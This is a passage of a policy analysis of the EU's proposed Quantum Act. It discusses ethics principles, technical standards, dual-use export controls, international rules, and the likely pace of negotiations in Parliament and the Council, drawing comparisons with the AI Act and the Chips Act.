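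In October, before the proposal came out, he had argued for early rules and called the present a "golden window" for regulation, as News.at's *Jetzt "goldenes Fenster" für Quantentechnologie-Regeln* (2026) reports. Spektrum's *Regeln für das Quantenzeitalter* similarly argues that quantum technologies could shift the balance of power and that politicians should shape them while there is time.

### Ethical principles

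Principles might change how brain scanners are used, for example. A hospital could use a scanner with quantum sensors to find where a patient's epileptic seizures begin. If the sensors became cheap and small enough to fit in a helmet, an employer might want to use them to see which drivers or crane operators are getting tired.

EU law already covers part of this. Data protection law puts strict conditions on health data, and the AI Act bans most AI systems that infer employees' emotions from their bodies. But the AI Act does not count tiredness as an emotion, so the ban would not apply to this helmet. Whether the employer could use it would depend mostly on data protection and labour law.

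The European Economic and Social Committee's *Quantum strategy* calls quantum technology "inherently neutral". The helmet example partly supports that view, because the problem comes from how the employer uses the data, and the law can regulate that use whatever the sensor is made of. But engineers also make choices that a later law can't easily undo. A sensor that processes its signals inside the helmet and sends out only a warning protects the driver far better than one that uploads a recording of the brain to the employer.

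A condition on public money could force a company to choose the first design, which a general principle in the Act would not do. EuroHPC could ask every applicant for a sensor grant to explain who will receive the data and why. Applicants to the EU's research programme already go through an ethics check, so the extra work would be small.

### Technical standards

Technical standards are agreed descriptions of how to build, test or measure something. They are usually voluntary, but buyers can demand them and laws can refer to them. Quantum technology needs standards so that companies count "logical qubits" the same way and can be compared, and so that national networks use the same key format and can be joined.

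Gasser has argued that standards can also serve some of the purposes of a law. In August 2025 he and colleagues from Cambridge, Harvard and Stanford proposed in the journal *Science* that countries agree on international standards before they legislate, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Quantum technologies* (2025). The researchers want a quality management system for quantum technologies. Under such a system, a company typically writes down how it identifies risks, who is responsible for them and what it does when something goes wrong. An outside auditor then checks whether the company follows its own procedures. Makers of medical devices have worked this way for decades.

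This approach adapts easily because experts can revise a standard without a vote in Parliament. Its weakness is that companies often write much of the standard themselves, since they have the experts and can afford to send them to meetings. An audit of procedures also can't show that a company should not build a product at all.

The EU's experience with AI supports setting standards early. The AI Act set duties for high-risk systems and relied on European standards bodies to work out the details. The standards came late, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing in November 2025 to postpone the duties. European and international committees on quantum standards already exist, so Parliament could amend the Quantum Act to request a few specific things from them, such as common tests for the machines in EuroHPC's grand challenges. This would not put any new duty on companies.

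### Military and other harmful uses

According to the European Parliament briefing, quantum technologies can both strengthen and threaten the EU's sovereignty because they have civilian and military uses. For example, the same clock can keep a hospital network running during a satellite failure or guide a missile. The introduction to the researchers' comments also mentions the use of quantum sensors in war.

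An EU law could do little about the armed forces' use of quantum devices. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A Quantum Act modelled on it would probably have the same exemption. Limits on quantum weapons systems would have to come from national governments or an international treaty.

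The EU has more influence over what companies sell abroad. Since November 2025, its list of "dual-use" goods, which need a licence for export, has included quantum computers with at least 34 qubits if their error rates are low enough. The licence requirement limits who can buy the machines but not what a buyer does with them. The European Quantum Industry Consortium wants faster licences and has asked to add South Korea to the countries covered by EU001, a general authorisation that lets companies export many listed goods to close partners without applying each time. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Export Controls*, points out that the consortium's paper contains no data on how long licences take.

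Those data would be worth collecting before Parliament and the Council decide. The present system does companies little harm if a licence for a Korean university takes two weeks, but if it takes nine months, a European startup could lose the order, while exempting a friendly country would carry little risk.

Funding rules can also limit military uses of quantum research. Horizon Europe, the EU's current research programme, requires projects to focus on civilian applications, but the Commission wants to open the next programme to dual-use work. Critics worried about military uses may therefore achieve more in the negotiations on that programme than in those on the Quantum Act.

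### A European position on international rules

Kettemann also wanted the Commission to set out a European vision for the responsible use of quantum technologies. In his view, technological sovereignty includes helping to decide the rules. He named the G7's common vision, the World Economic Forum's governance principles and the OECD's recommendation as starting points.

The Council of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its Recommendation on Quantum Technologies in May 2026. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but member governments are expected to follow them, and the organisation usually checks whether they do. Binding laws can also draw on them. The EU's AI Act, for example, closely follows the OECD's earlier definition of an AI system.

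Shared legal definitions of quantum technology would be useful, because it is still uncertain which devices the Act's purchasing rule would cover. If European, American and Japanese laws used the same definitions, a company would not have to check separately in each market whether its magnetic sensor counts as quantum technology.

China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, so their agreements won't bind one of the strongest quantum powers, even politically. China does take part in the international standards bodies, which further supports Gasser's approach, but talks that include China will be slower and are unlikely to settle anything about military use.

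A law is also an odd place to set out a diplomatic position. The Commission and the governments could publish a position separately in a few months and change it as needed. Kettemann's complaint is a stronger criticism of Europe's quantum policy as a whole than of this text.

### Support first or rules first

Investors and industry groups reply that companies need help before they need restrictions. Months before the proposal, *Europe urged to boost quantum investment amid funding gap* quoted Daiva Rakauskaitė, a partner at the investment firm Aneli Capital, who warned that any regulation now "would only slow the growth of the quantum sector". Investors in startups have an interest in saying this, but rules written too early can also miss their target. If a 2019 law had imposed special duties on machines with 20 million physical qubits, the leading estimate at the time for breaking RSA, its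 threshold would be 20 times too high by the 2025 estimate.

Most of the clear duties in the Quantum Act would fall on governments and public buyers. A company that builds a quantum computer would mainly have to meet conditions if it wants public money or contracts. The AI Act, by contrast, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and attaches duties to others, such as software that selects job applicants. Companies that break the bans can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

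The Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft had no real rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so Parliament and the Council had to add them during the negotiations. Opponents of early regulation can point out that the experts failed to foresee the most important product, while supporters can answer that Europe could respond within about a year because it already had a draft law.

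In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it and change is expensive. Quantum computing is at the early stage. Quantum computers have so few uses that nobody can yet write a sensible list of which to forbid, and breaking into other people's encrypted data is already a crime.

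This is a good argument against copying the AI Act's bans and fines. But Kettemann asks for principles, standards and questions in a grant application, and the argument is weak against these because they impose little burden and are easy to revise. Sensors deserve more attention than computers because the first sensors are already in use. A clause requiring the Commission to review the need for rules every two or three years would also help, provided the Commission assessed each technology separately.

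### The way through Parliament and the Council

Parliament seems not to have named a rapporteur by early December. Its industry and research committee handled the Chips Act and is the natural choice to lead. The internal market committee could claim the purchasing rules, and the trade, defence and budget committees may also seek a role. Parliament took about seven months to settle a similar dispute over which committees would lead on the AI Act.

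National parliaments have eight weeks to object if they think the EU should leave the matter to the member states. If enough of them object, the Commission has to reconsider the proposal, but it may keep the text. The European Economic and Social Committee will also give a non-binding opinion.

Ireland chairs most of the Council's meetings until the end of December 2026, so it has time to do little more than start the discussion. Lithuania takes over for the first half of 2027, Greece for the second half and Italy for the first half of 2028. The chair sets the agenda, drafts compromises and represents the governments in talks with Parliament.

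The negotiations will probably concentrate on four questions:

- **Foreign suppliers.** The EU's trade commitments make it hard to remove the exception for WTO partners, so governments are more likely to argue about security restrictions and reserved parts.
- **The Commission's powers.** Governments will want a vote before the Commission sets encryption deadlines or reserves a component. The usual solution is a committee of national officials that can block a decision.
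- **National research programmes.** Large countries will resist anything that lets the EU redirect their money, while smaller ones have more to gain from shared facilities.
- **Ethics and standards.** Parliament is the likeliest source of additions. It widened the AI Act's bans and added a duty for some users to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

The Act's funding is not on this list because Parliament and the Council will mostly decide it in the separate talks on the long-term budget. They could still delay the Act while they wait for those talks to finish.

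Earlier laws give an idea of how long the process may take. The Net-Zero Industry Act, which supports factories for clean technologies, was one of the faster ones to pass.

| Law | From proposal to political deal | From proposal to entry into force | Quantum Act in force at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Industry Act | 11 months | 15 months | March 2028 |
| Chips Act | 14 months | 19 months | July 2028 |
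| AI Act | 32 months | 39 months | March 2030 |

The Chips Act is the best guide to the timetable because it has a similar structure and probably the same lead committee. If the Quantum Act moved at the same pace, ministers would agree on their position in September 2027 and reach a deal with Parliament in February 2028. The recent findings about encryption could speed up the process. But it could also take longer, because the Chips Act had no comparable ownership test for public purchasing and a global chip shortage made governments eager to finish it.

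Mid-2028 is a reasonable estimate for the Act's entry into force, though late 2028 is also plausible. If the Act enters into force in mid-2028 and its purchasing rule for encryption starts six months later, public buyers would first have to follow the rule around the beginning of 2029. The next European elections are due in June 2029, and Parliament normally holds its last votes about two months earlier. If the Act is unfinished by then, the newly elected members will decide whether to continue with it.
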